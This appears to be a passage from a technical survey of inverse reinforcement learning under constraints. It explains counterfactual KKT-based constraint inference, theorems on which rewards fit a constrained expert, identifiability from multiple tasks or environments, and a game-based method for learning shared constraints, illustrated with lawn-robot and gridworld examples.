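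The method's first kind of evidence comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a constrained optimum and its multipliers must satisfy. These conditions can reveal a lot if the observer already knows the form of the constraint. In one test, a quadcopter had to avoid a sphere with a known center, and the method recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly from a single trajectory. No path went through the sphere, but its known shape implied that the whole interior was forbidden. In another test, a walking robot had to stay on one side of a line at −3.0, and the method estimated that the line was at −2.05.

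If the constraint's form is unknown, the method represents it with a neural network and adds counterfactuals. It takes a 24-step segment of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions to produce 64 alternatives, and uses the learned dynamics to predict where each would lead. It then compares the reward of each alternative with that of the expert's actions from the same state, including an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step. Without this estimate, an alternative could look good just because its reward came early, even if it ended in a bad position. The method keeps the alternatives that score higher than the expert's actions and trains the network to classify them as violations.

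Zhang and colleagues prove that this selection is correct when the expert is globally optimal and both the dynamics and the estimate of future reward are exact. If an alternative with higher reward satisfied the constraint throughout, the expert could have followed it, continued in the best permissible way, and collected more reward than it did. That would contradict the expert's optimality, so the alternative must break the constraint somewhere.

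The proof guarantees a violation at only one of the 24 steps, so the problem of the two-cell shortcut recurs. The method handles it by raising the predicted violation averaged over all 24. When the researchers checked how often this was justified on five simulated robots, 92% to 100% of the selected alternatives contained a real violation, and 75% to 100% of their individual states were in violation. The method is less reliable early in a path. For a running robot that had to stay on one side of a line, none of the selected alternatives had broken the constraint after one step, while 83% were in violation at the last step.

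Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs a dataset of behavior that may break the constraint. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. For this comparison, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe for both methods, so the overlap measures how well each method ranks positions, but not how well it locates the unsafe region's boundary.

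On the five robots, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. A four-legged robot with a speed limit improved most, from 87.5 violating steps per 1,000 to 2.8, while its reward fell by about 10%. This task suits the counterfactual test because the robot earns reward for speed, so almost any alternative that earns more reward breaks the limit. But a two-legged robot with the same kind of limit still broke it on 74 steps per 1,000. CF-KKT learned its constraints from safe demonstrations alone, but the researchers then trained the policies on a dataset that included violations, after removing whatever the learned constraint rejected.

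They also tried each kind of evidence separately. With counterfactuals alone, the network ranked states well by how likely they were to be unsafe, but it rejected every transition in the test data for all five robots, because nothing in its training showed that any behavior was allowed. With the expert evidence alone, it was too permissive for four of the five. For the four-legged robot with the speed limit, 77% of transitions were safe, but it accepted 99%, while the full method accepted 68%.

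The boundary's position also depends on a term that keeps the network from rating the expert's behavior as far inside the safe region. Removing this term from a version of the method without the KKT optimality conditions made the network accept more transitions for every robot. Zhang and colleagues note that having to set such weights separately for each environment is one of the method's limitations.

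## Which rewards fit an expert who obeys known constraints: theorems and a gridworld test

So far the observer has usually known the reward and looked for the constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the dynamics, costs and budgets and infers the reward. This suits cases where the safety rules are written down but the goal is not. For example, an observer may know the speed limit on every road but not how a driver weighs speed against comfort.

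Both problems use the KKT conditions. Zhang and colleagues write them with one set of multipliers for the constraint at each time step and another for the dynamics, then solve for the constraint. Here the observer solves for the reward instead.

### The rewards that fit

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the entries of its occupancy measure. The points that the dynamics allow form a solid with flat faces, and each budget cuts off part of it. A reward is a direction in the same space, and an agent with no entropy bonus picks a point as far as possible in that direction. If the point is in the middle of a face, the reward must point straight out of that face. If it is on an edge or at a corner, a range of directions would lead to the same choice. This range is the normal cone at that point, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses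 it to describe every reward that fits an unconstrained optimal expert.

A regularizer f, such as minus the entropy bonus, shifts this set of directions. At the expert's point μ, the slope of the objective is r − ∇f(μ), where ∇f(μ) is the gradient of the regularizer. Because the objective is concave, μ is optimal exactly when no permitted move from it goes uphill:

(r − ∇f(μ))·(μ′ − μ) ≤ 0 for every μ′ in F

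As before, F is the set of occupancy measures that stay within budget. The condition means that r − ∇f(μ) lies in the normal cone of F at μ. The paper's first main theorem works out what this cone contains. A reward fits the expert exactly when it has the form

r = ∇f(μ) + u + Σ ξᵢΨᵢ − Σ κ(s, a) e(s, a)

Here u is any potential shaping. The first sum covers the active constraints, each with its cost Ψᵢ and any multiplier ξᵢ ≥ 0. The second sum covers the state-action pairs that the expert never uses, where e(s, a) is a reward of 1 for the pair (s, a) and 0 for all others, and κ(s, a) is any number ≥ 0.

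The shaping term is there because under the dynamics a policy can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives. All the points therefore lie in one flat slice of the space, and shaping is perpendicular to that slice, so it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. The constraint term is there because an expert that has used up its budget can't go further, so adding reward for exceeding the budget doesn't change its behavior. The last term is there because no frequency can fall below zero. If the expert already avoids an action completely, making that action less rewarding changes nothing.

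Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set up constrained IRL as a search for the reward that minimizes the expert's shortfall from the best behavior within budget. They prove as a corollary that if some reward makes the expert optimal, the minimum shortfall is zero, and the rewards that achieve it are exactly those in the formula.

The lawn robot shows how large this set can be. Suppose it has an entropy bonus and may still spend at most 45% of its time on the lawn. The multiplier is still 1, and the robot tosses a fair coin at every step. For an entropy-regularized expert with more than one state, ∇f(μ) is log π(a|s), which here is −0.69 for every pair. A constant counts as shaping, so the rewards that fit are

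r = shaping + c × (1 on the lawn, 0 on the path), for any c ≥ 0

The true reward has c = 1, but the data fit a robot that is indifferent to grass (c = 0) or finds it a hundred times as attractive (c = 100) just as well. Without the budget, the robot's behavior depends on c. It steps onto the lawn 50% of the time when c = 0, 71% when c = 1, and 94% when c = 3.

An observer who ignored the budget and ran ordinary IRL would get the formula without the constraint term, which leaves only c = 0. This reward fits the behavior perfectly, but the observer would wrongly conclude that the robot is indifferent between grass and pavement. More generally, any reward that fits exactly under ordinary IRL also fits the constrained expert, with all multipliers at zero.

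If the expert leaves part of its budget unused, the constraint term disappears and the constraint adds no ambiguity about the reward. But an observer with limited data can only estimate the expert's average cost. With an estimate of 0.449 and a budget of 0.45, the observer can't tell whether the constraint is active, and therefore whether the reward of the lawn has a definite value or only a lower bound.

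The formula also works in the other direction. If the observer knows r and the expert is entropy-regularized, rearranging it gives

Σ ξᵢΨᵢ = r − log π − u

With a single active constraint, the behavior thus determines the cost up to a positive multiple and shaping. For the lawn robot, the right-hand side is a constant plus 1 on the lawn, which is the true cost. With two active constraints, the observer learns only the weighted sum of their costs and can't separate the two.

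The theorem assumes Slater's condition, so it doesn't cover a ban. An observer who knows about a ban can delete the forbidden actions from the model and apply the theorem to the rest, but the expert's behavior then gives no information about the rewards of those actions.

### What the regularizer contributes

For an entropy-regularized expert without constraints, both sums in the formula vanish, and the formula reduces to Cao and colleagues' result that the reward is known up to shaping. The slope of the entropy becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero, so the expert uses every action and the sum over unused actions is empty.

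Other regularizers lack this property. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare entropy with half the sum of the squared frequencies, using the two-action agent without its constraint. The second action still earns 2 more than the first. If the agent takes the second action with probability p, the slope of the objective in p under the squared regularizer is 3 − 2p, which is still 1 at p = 100%. The agent therefore never takes the first action, and lowering that action's reward further would not change its behavior.

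The table shows what an observer who knows the regularizer can conclude about the difference between the two rewards, which is really 2.

| Agent | Share of second action | Terms besides shaping | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, no constraint | 88% | gradient | exactly 2 |
| Entropy, 75% limit | 75% | gradient, constraint cost | at least 1.10 |
| Squared frequencies, no constraint | 100% | gradient, unused action | at least 1 |
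| No regularizer or constraint | 100% | unused action | at least 0 |

The squared regularizer can also give an exact answer if the preference is weak enough. When the second action earns only 0.5 more, the agent takes it 75% of the time. Because the agent uses both actions, the last sum is empty again. But an observer who assumed an entropy bonus would infer a difference of 1.10 from the same 75%. The answer is exact only because the observer assumes a particular form of randomness, so if that assumption is wrong, the answer is too. Sparse Tsallis entropy, another regularizer that IRL researchers use, also lets the expert drop actions altogether.

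### When every fitting reward leads to the same behavior

All rewards in the set predict the expert's behavior equally well under the original conditions, but their predictions may differ under new dynamics or budgets. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say IRL generalizes to a collection of dynamics and budgets if, in each case, all the fitting rewards give the same optimal behavior. Their second main theorem assumes a strictly convex regularizer whose slope, like that of entropy, is infinite at the edge. Under this assumption, IRL generalizes to all dynamics near the original and to all budgets if and only if every fitting reward equals the true one plus a constant.

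The "if" direction holds because adding a constant to the reward never changes which policy is best. For the "only if" direction, the budgets can be raised until no constraint is active. Two rewards then produce the same behavior only if they differ by shaping, which depends on the dynamics. A difference that leaves behavior unchanged under all the nearby dynamics must therefore be a shaping for every one of them. The proof shows that any neighborhood, however small, contains two sets of dynamics whose shapings have only the constants in common, so the difference must be a constant.

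We can check this on the lawn robot. Let Φ(path) and Φ(lawn) be the two values of a shaping function, and suppose that an attempt to step from the path onto the lawn now fails with probability ε, leaving the robot where it was. For the three other moves, the old shaping is still correct. For this one, the old shaping subtracts 0.9 Φ(lawn), while the new dynamics call for subtracting

0.9 [(1 − ε) Φ(lawn) + ε Φ(path)]

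The two agree only if Φ(lawn) = Φ(path), which makes the shaping constant. Even a slip rate of one in a thousand rules out any non-constant shaping.

The difference between the two expressions, 0.9 ε [Φ(lawn) − Φ(path)], acts as a penalty on each attempt to step onto the grass. With the shaping from the first section, where Φ was 10 on the lawn and 0 on the path, the penalty is 9ε. On the slippery ground in that section, ε was 0.9, so the penalty was 8.1, which is why the robot never left the path. If the robot slipped only once in a thousand attempts, the penalty would be 0.009 and it would hardly behave differently.

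The theorem requires exact agreement, so a reward that fails its test may still be good enough under similar dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) makes this precise for experts without constraints, using the largest angle between the space of shapings for the old dynamics and the space for the new ones. If this angle is small and the learned reward makes the original expert nearly optimal, the loss under the new dynamics is also small. With entropy regularization, however, a constant in the bound can worsen exponentially as the agent looks further ahead, so the bound offers little reassurance for long tasks.

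No such approximation helps with the constraint term. The lawn robot's c can be any number from zero up, and the whole range matters once the budget is lifted, even if the dynamics stay the same.

A second corollary follows by counting. If the reward can be any function of state and action, shaping alone leaves as many free directions as there are states, and only one of them is the harmless constant. An unrestricted reward class therefore never generalizes in this sense when there is more than one state, with or without an active constraint. Letting the reward depend on the next state as well makes matters worse, because the behavior depends only on the average over next states. In a world with 36 states and 4 actions, such a reward has 5,184 entries, which determine 144 averages, and the other 5,040 dimensions are invisible. (The paper's own formula gives 5,148, but this is a slip in the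 counting.)

### Restricting the possible rewards

The observer can get around this by assuming that the reward is built from a limited set of features. Write it as r = Φw, where the columns of the matrix Φ are now the features and w is a list of unknown weights. Put the shapings and the constraint costs side by side in a second matrix, Ξ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under the same assumptions as before, the observer recovers the true reward exactly if

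rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. The condition means that zero is the only reward in the class that is a combination of shaping and constraint costs. Any two rewards in the class that fit the expert's behavior differ by such a combination, so they must be equal.

In a simple example, a robot waits, sweeps or mops at each step and may mop at most 10% of the time. The example has one state, so shaping only adds the same constant to every reward. Sweeping earns ln 3, or about 1.10, and the other two actions earn nothing. With an entropy bonus and no limit, the robot would mop 20% of the time. With the limit, it waits on 22.5% of steps, sweeps on 67.5% and mops on 10%.

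Suppose the observer assumes that only sweeping can earn a reward. In the action order above, the feature is (0, 1, 0), the shaping is (1, 1, 1) and the cost is (0, 0, 1). These three vectors, one from the feature and two from Ξ, are linearly independent, so the condition holds. The robot sweeps three times as often as it waits, so the observer infers the correct reward for sweeping, ln 3.

If the observer allows that mopping may earn something too, there are two features, one identical to the cost. The combined rank is 3, while the separate ranks add up to 4, so the condition fails. The observer still learns the reward for sweeping, but knows only that mopping earns at least −0.81.

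The exact answer in the narrower class depends on an assumption that the observer can't test from the data. If mopping really earned 1, the robot would still mop 10% of the time and sweep three times as often as it waited, so the observer would infer the same reward. Without the limit, however, the robot would mop 40% of the time, twice as often as the observer would predict.

In the narrow class, waiting and mopping earn the same reward, so an observer who ignores the limit cannot explain why the robot mops less than it waits. Ordinary IRL matches only the share of sweeping, which requires a reward of 1.42, and predicts that the robot mops 16% of the time.

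The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. It includes the cost of every constraint, active or not, regardless of how much of the budget the expert uses. If the robot chose to mop only 5% of the time under the 10% limit, the observer could work out the rewards for both sweeping and mopping, even though the condition would still fail.

When no restriction is justified, the observer has to pick a reward from the set another way. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider an expert without constraints whose behavior must carry over to new dynamics and a new cost budget. They look for the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded subset of the rewards that fit the expert's behavior. For each reward, the loss is the best achievable total reward minus the policy's own total. The best achievable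 total doesn't depend on the policy, and the policy's own total is linear in the reward, so the observer only has to plan with the average reward.

The result depends on which rewards are averaged. Lazzati and Metelli show that the common practice of treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favors some policies over others before any data are observed, and they construct an alternative that doesn't. An active constraint would make the problem harder, since the lawn robot's behavior puts no upper limit on c. Averaging c from 0 to 2 gives the correct value of 1, but averaging from 0 to 10 gives 5 and leads to the prediction that the unconstrained robot steps onto the lawn 99% of the time.

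### The gridworld experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighboring cell. The expert is entropy-regularized and receives a reward of 0.5 in each of two cells and nothing elsewhere. Each of two rectangles of cells has its own constraint, which limits the expert to at most 2% of its discounted time there.

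The researchers tried two classes of rewards that depend only on the cell. The smaller class has a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells and satisfies the rank condition. The larger class has a feature for each of the 36 cells in the grid and fails the condition, because it can represent both constants and the constraint costs.

For each class, they ran IRL once with the constraints and once without. The learner was given the expert's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error. They then computed the best behavior for each learned reward, first with the original budgets and then with budgets so large that they no longer mattered. The table shows how far this behavior fell short of the best possible under the true reward.

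| Method | Reward class | Shortfall, original budgets | Shortfall, constraints lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained IRL | 20 boundary cells | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Constrained IRL | all 36 cells | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
| Unconstrained IRL | 20 boundary cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Unconstrained IRL | all 36 cells | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The first row is what the rank condition predicts. The learner recovers the reward almost perfectly, and lifting the constraints does no harm.

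In the second row, the shortfall grows from practically nothing to 0.0017. That is still small, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will be. While a constraint is active, the learner could add a huge reward to the cells the constraint covers and fit the expert just as well. An agent with that reward would go straight to those cells once the constraint was removed. This algorithm, starting from weights of zero, found a reward with a small shortfall, but another algorithm might choose a much worse reward that fits the expert equally well.

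The two rows for unconstrained IRL show a trade-off. The smaller class can't represent a penalty for the constrained cells, so the learned reward does badly even with the original budgets. The larger class can represent the penalty and does ten times better with those budgets. But it does twice as badly as the smaller class after the constraints are lifted, because its learned reward still penalizes cells that are no longer constrained.

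The 0.010 in the last row is odd because unconstrained IRL should have been able to match the expert exactly in the original setting. The costs depend only on the cell, so the larger class contains the true reward minus the multipliers times the costs, and the paper's equivalence result then makes an exact match possible. The researchers don't discuss the figure. It may come from incomplete optimization or from the cap on the weights in their appendix's algorithm.

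Most of the 0.59 shortfall is lost entropy bonus, which the objective includes along with the task reward. The paper reports that the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures add up to 0.28 in this case. By its definitions, the agent therefore spends at most 14% of its time in the wrong places. No cell has a reward above 0.5, so this can account for at most 0.07 of the shortfall. The rest must come from the entropy bonus, so the agent's actions are less random than is optimal under the true objective.

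### How many demonstrations are enough

Real observers have a finite number of demonstrations instead of the exact occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a bound for rewards with d features, where no feature exceeds R in size and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned behavior falls short of the expert's by at most ε if the number of demonstrations N satisfies

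N ≥ (32R²/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

and each demonstration lasts at least ln(ε/8R)/ln γ steps. The argument has two parts. Cutting the demonstrations short loses only rewards that discounting has made negligible, and averaging over many demonstrations brings every feature's estimated frequency close to its true value.

For the grid with all 36 features, R is 1. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and an assumed discount factor of 0.9, the bound requires 23,272 demonstrations of 42 steps. Reducing ε to 0.01 requires 100 times as many, about 2.3 million. An agent in this grid can't average more than 0.5 in task reward, so an error of 0.1 is substantial.

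The bound applies to behavior under the original constraints and dynamics. Since the learner plans within the known budgets, its behavior satisfies them however poor the data are. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, an ε of 0.1 also means that the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, summed over all actions, average at most 0.45 in the states the expert visits. But the bound doesn't limit how far the learned reward can be from the true one, and no amount of data could shrink the set of rewards that fit the exact occupancy measure.

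The researchers also ran the algorithm on 10 to 10,000 demonstrations of 10,000 steps each, repeating every setting ten times. The policy from constrained IRL approached the expert's as the data grew, while the policy from unconstrained IRL remained far from it. The recovered rewards were much closer to the truth when the learner limited the sum of the absolute weights than when it limited the sum of their squares. The researchers suggest that limiting the sum of the absolute weights favors rewards that are zero in most cells, as the true reward is.

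These runs gave the learner a considerable advantage. The true weights are 0.5 for two cells and zero for the rest, so their absolute values sum to 1 and the square root of the sum of their squares is 1/√2. The researchers set the limits on these two quantities at exactly those values. Choosing limits this well requires knowing the size of the true reward. The limits also put unconstrained IRL at a disadvantage, because they leave little room for the penalties it needs to explain the expert's detours. The researchers suspect that its large policy errors arise because no reward in the class fits.

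*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by the same two researchers, improves the rate for IRL without constraints. The bound above requires four times the data to halve the error. The later paper proves that, once there are enough demonstrations, twice the data is sufficient to halve both the squared error in the weights and the excess divergence between the learned and true distributions of trajectories. It also extends the results on which rewards fit an expert to general sets of states and actions, such as continuous positions and speeds, whereas the constrained theorems cover only finite sets.

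They also assume that the expert is exactly optimal, which matters most for the constraint term. Suppose the lawn robot is slightly suboptimal and spends 44% of its time on the lawn when it is allowed 45%. An observer who takes this as optimal will conclude that the constraint is inactive, and the formula will then give a precise but wrong reward for the lawn, with c slightly below zero when its true value is 1.

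## Several tasks or several environments: how variation narrows the explanations

Many rewards can explain what an expert does in a single environment. If the observer sees the same expert under new conditions, only the rewards that also explain the new behavior remain. The observer can change the task by adding a known reward, or change the dynamics. Either change can determine an unknown reward almost completely, but much less is known about what such changes reveal about constraints.

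### Adding a known task reward

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that acts on behalf of the same person in one task after another. In each task, the person's reward is

Y(s) = θ(s) + R(s)

The learner is given the task's reward, R, but not θ, which is the same in every task and covers the person's safety concerns and general preferences. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers courtesies such as not boxing in other cars. Both R and θ depend only on the state, and the person acts optimally, without an entropy bonus.

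At best, the learner can find θ up to an additive constant. Any other difference between two candidates θ and θ′ changes behavior in some task. If the task reward R is −θ′, a person with θ′ has a total reward of zero everywhere and is indifferent, while a person with θ prefers some states to others. Even doubling θ changes behavior in some task, because the known task reward does not double with it.

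If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each state, the person can stay or move permanently to a reference state where both rewards are zero. Suppose the reference state is the path and θ on the lawn is −0.6, but the learner knows only that θ is between −1 and 1.

| Task reward on the lawn | The person | What the learner infers about θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | leaves | at most 0 |
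| 0.5 | leaves | at most −0.5 |
| 0.75 | stays | at least −0.75 |
| 0.625 | stays | at least −0.625 |

Each task halves the remaining range, so seven are enough to find θ to within 0.01. The same seven tasks work for any number of states, because the learner can test all the states at once. But each demonstration must show how often the person visits every state, which a single trajectory may not do.

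### When the tasks come from outside

Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. In the second protocol of Amin and colleagues, tasks arrive in any order, even the worst possible order for the learner, and the learner proposes a policy for each. If the policy falls short of the person's optimum by more than ε, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behavior.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidates for θ and plans with the one at its center. After a mistake, it knows that the true θ favors the person's policy over its own, while the center did not. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. A small region around the true θ always survives, so the number of mistakes can't exceed

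2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

where d is the number of unknown rewards, one fewer than the number of states. For a grid of 36 cells and ε = 0.1, this is nearly 14,000. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d in the worst case, since the tasks may test only one state at a time.

The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes, but not how serious they are. That matters less when a person reviews each policy before the learner uses it. In another version of the protocol, the learner acts first and the person steps in at the state where it went wrong, so a mistake could already have done harm.

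A learner can make few mistakes without finding θ. If the same task keeps coming back, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. Amin and colleagues prove that θ is known to within ε once no possible task could cause another mistake, but a learner that can't choose its tasks can't make this happen. A learner that can choose R but not the environment can still identify θ if different policies lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. It learns nothing in an environment where actions have no effect.

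### Safety preferences and budgets

A fixed penalty for driving on the lawn fits this model exactly because it is a negative value of θ. A ban fits less well because a person who may never stay on the lawn leaves in every test, so the binary search ends near −1, the lowest value the learner considers. From these tests, the learner can conclude only that the penalty is at least as large as the biggest task reward tried. A machine that treated −1 as the true value would drive onto the lawn for a task reward of 1.5.

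A budget doesn't fit at all. Suppose θ is zero, but the person may spend at most 45% of the time on the lawn. Whenever the lawn has a higher reward than the path, the person spends some time there. The binary search checks only whether that time is zero, so it finds no penalty. A machine built on this result would stay on the lawn all the time.

Without an entropy bonus, a share of 45% can be optimal under a fixed reward only if the lawn and the path are equally good. That requires a penalty of 0.5 when the task reward is 0.5, but a penalty of 0.25 when it is 0.25. No single θ fits both tasks, so demonstrations with different task rewards can reveal that what looked like a penalty in one task is a budget. Amin and colleagues assume that some θ fits every task, so their guarantees don't cover this case.

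### Changing the dynamics

The observer can also watch experts with the same reward in different environments. In one environment, an entropy-regularized expert reveals its reward only up to shaping. With two environments, the same reward has to satisfy

r(s, a) = log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ E₁[v₁(s′)]

r(s, a) = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ E₂[v₂(s′)]

where the observer knows the policies π₁ and π₂ and the dynamics, but not the value functions v₁ and v₂. Setting the right-hand sides equal gives one equation for each state-action pair, with two unknowns for each state. This is how Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to a constant.

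How much is enough? Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that is easy to compute. Let the columns of U₁ and U₂ span the shapings for the two environments, and let |S| be the number of states. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank [U₁, U₂] = 2|S| − 1

The rank can't reach 2|S| because constants are shapings in both environments. The condition means that the two environments share no other shapings.

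The lawn robot passes this test if half of its attempts to step from the path onto the lawn fail in the second environment. The shaped reward in the table comes from the first section. It gives −8 for a step from the path toward the lawn and, on firm ground, leads to the same behavior as the true reward.

| Ground and reward | On the path, tries for the lawn | On the lawn, stays |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, either reward | 71% | 71% |
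| Slippery, true reward | 66% | 79% |
| Slippery, shaped reward | 23% | 99.9% |

To recover the true reward, let x be the extra reward for choosing the lawn over the path when the robot is on the path, and y the same when it is on the lawn. Let D and D′ be the amounts by which being on the lawn is worth more than being on the path, on firm and slippery ground. The logarithms of the observed odds give

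Firm: x + 0.9D = 0.90 and y + 0.9D = 0.90

Slippery: x + 0.45D′ = 0.67 and y + 0.9D′ = 1.34

The first line implies that x = y. The second then gives D′ = 1.49 and x = y = 0, so D = 1. The reward doesn't depend on the action, and it is 1 higher on the lawn than on the path, which is correct.

Rolland and colleagues tested the method on a 100-cell grid where moves went to a random neighboring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. That difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Changing only the discount factor also worked.

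Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when part of the state changes independently of the agent and of everything else. For example, if an expert earns a bonus on windy days, the bonus doesn't affect its behavior in any environment, because it can't influence the wind.

An observer who cannot identify the reward may still be able to predict behavior in a new environment, as long as watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. In a grid with random wind, watching four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to predict the best behavior under any other pattern, though not to identify the reward.

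### How different the environments must be

The rank condition is either true or false, and even a tiny difference in the dynamics can make it true. If only one attempt in a thousand fails, the lawn robot still satisfies it. But the true and shaped rewards then predict behavior that differs by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and an observer would need around a million choices to tell them apart.

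Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 how badly this can go wrong. Their example has a good state, which pays 1, and a bad state, which pays 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect, and in the second they have almost none. The two pass the rank test, yet a reward with the opposite sign explains both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, the good state is permanent and an agent in the bad state can choose whether to leave. An agent with the reversed reward stays in the bad state about 96% of the time at each step, and on average loses about 4.81 of an attainable 16.2. (The paper's formula for the third environment gives the choice to an agent in the good state, but the 4.81 matches the version described here.)

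Instead of a yes-or-no test, they use the smallest angle between the two sets of shapings, leaving aside the constants they share. Call this angle α. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, an agent trained on that reward in any environment loses at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(α/2)]

where η and σ depend on the regularizer, the environments and the range of possible rewards. For the lawn robot, α is about 12 degrees when half the attempts fail and 0.02 degrees when one in a thousand does. With the same constants, the bound is about 400,000 times worse in the second case.

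The bound is useful mainly for comparing pairs of environments, because its constants are very large. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, one factor alone is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The paper's experiments support the comparison. A reward was learned from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle and improved both the learned reward and its performance in new environments.

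A learner may also be able to choose where to watch the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that first goes through each available environment in turn, then picks those that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. In the available environments, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Other environments may have an additional loss that no amount of data can remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

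In a test with 100 mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 demonstrations from mazes taken in turn. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In such mazes, an entropy-regularized expert moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

Actively selecting environments helps less when they are all about equally different. After 100 demonstrations from ten such environments, the worst loss in 1,000 new environments was 0.029 with active selection and 0.032 without. When some of the ten were much more alike than others, the worst loss was 0.126 with active selection and 0.196 without. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also argues for varied environments, because even unlimited feedback in one environment may not identify the reward well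 enough for another.

### When the experts obey a constraint

All these theorems are about rewards, and no counterpart has been proved for unknown constraints. Yue and colleagues point out that the work on several experts deals with ordinary MDPs, while their own result on transferring constraints assumes a single expert in one environment.

The proofs don't carry over directly, because they need one reward that explains the expert in every environment. A penalty can replace a budget in any one environment, but its size depends on the dynamics. For the lawn robot with an entropy bonus and a budget of 45%, the matching penalty is 1 on firm ground and about 0.23 when half the attempts fail, so no common reward explains its behavior in both cases. As with changing task rewards, the lack of a common reward is evidence against a fixed penalty, though it could also mean that the observer has misjudged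 the expert's randomness.

If the observer knows the budget and wants to learn the reward, a second environment only partly helps. Under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula for constrained experts, the reward can include any amount of extra reward for behavior that an active budget limits. Changing the dynamics can rule out the shapings, but this extra reward fits every environment where the budget is active.

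Without a budget, the lawn robot would spend 64% of its time on the lawn when the ground is firm and 51% when half its attempts fail. The budget of 45% is active in both environments, so observing both puts no upper limit on the lawn's reward. When only one attempt in ten succeeds, the robot spends just 22% of its time on the lawn, so the budget is inactive. The observer can combine this behavior with the behavior on firm ground to recover the reward up to a constant. Finding an environment where the constraint is inactive is therefore more useful than adding more where it is active.

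For hard constraints, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* uses experts with different preferences instead of different dynamics. It marks a state as forbidden only if removing that state makes the demonstrations more likely in every group of experts. A state that any group visits even once therefore cannot be marked as forbidden, so groups with more varied goals leave fewer candidates. But a state that no group has much reason to enter can still be marked as forbidden. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only what the constraints have in common, but they leave this to future work.

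## Recovering maze walls from ten tasks with known rewards

Different tasks in the same environment often share a constraint. A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, a 2023 paper by Kim, Swamy and colleagues, describes a way to learn such a constraint from experts who pursue different rewards. The learner knows every reward but, unlike the one in Amin and colleagues' work, doesn't need to choose the tasks or question the experts. In the main experiment, each task is to reach one of ten goals in a maze, and the learner has to find the walls.

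### A game between a policy and a constraint

With a single task, the learner knows the reward r and has demonstrations of the expert's policy π_E. It also has a class C of candidate constraints, each of which assigns a cost to every state-action pair, and it assumes that the true constraint c* is in the class. Write J(π, f) for the expected total of f over T steps under policy π. The learner wants the policy that maximizes

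J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in C

Because c* is one of the candidates, any policy that meets this condition is at least as safe as the expert.

To satisfy every candidate, the learner only has to satisfy the one it violates most. Attaching a multiplier λ to that candidate turns the problem into a game:

max over c in C and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

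The policy player chooses π to maximize its reward minus the penalty. The constraint player chooses c and λ to maximize the expert's lead over the learner.

In each round of this game, the policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost under the current candidate is no higher than the expert's. This is an ordinary CMDP, and the algorithm solves it by raising λ when the policy's cost is above the expert's and lowering λ when it is below. The constraint player then considers the policies from all rounds so far and picks the candidate that maximizes their cost minus the expert's. A regularization term keeps its choice from changing too much between rounds.

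On the nine-cell grid, where the expert goes around the forbidden bottom-center cell, the game ends quickly. Suppose every candidate constraint gives each cell a cost between 0 and 1. With no constraint at first, the policy player takes the two-step route through the bottom-center cell. The constraint player gains by putting a cost on cells that the learner visits and the expert doesn't, and the bottom-center cell is the only one. The policy player must then take the expert's four-step route, and no candidate can distinguish the learner from the expert.

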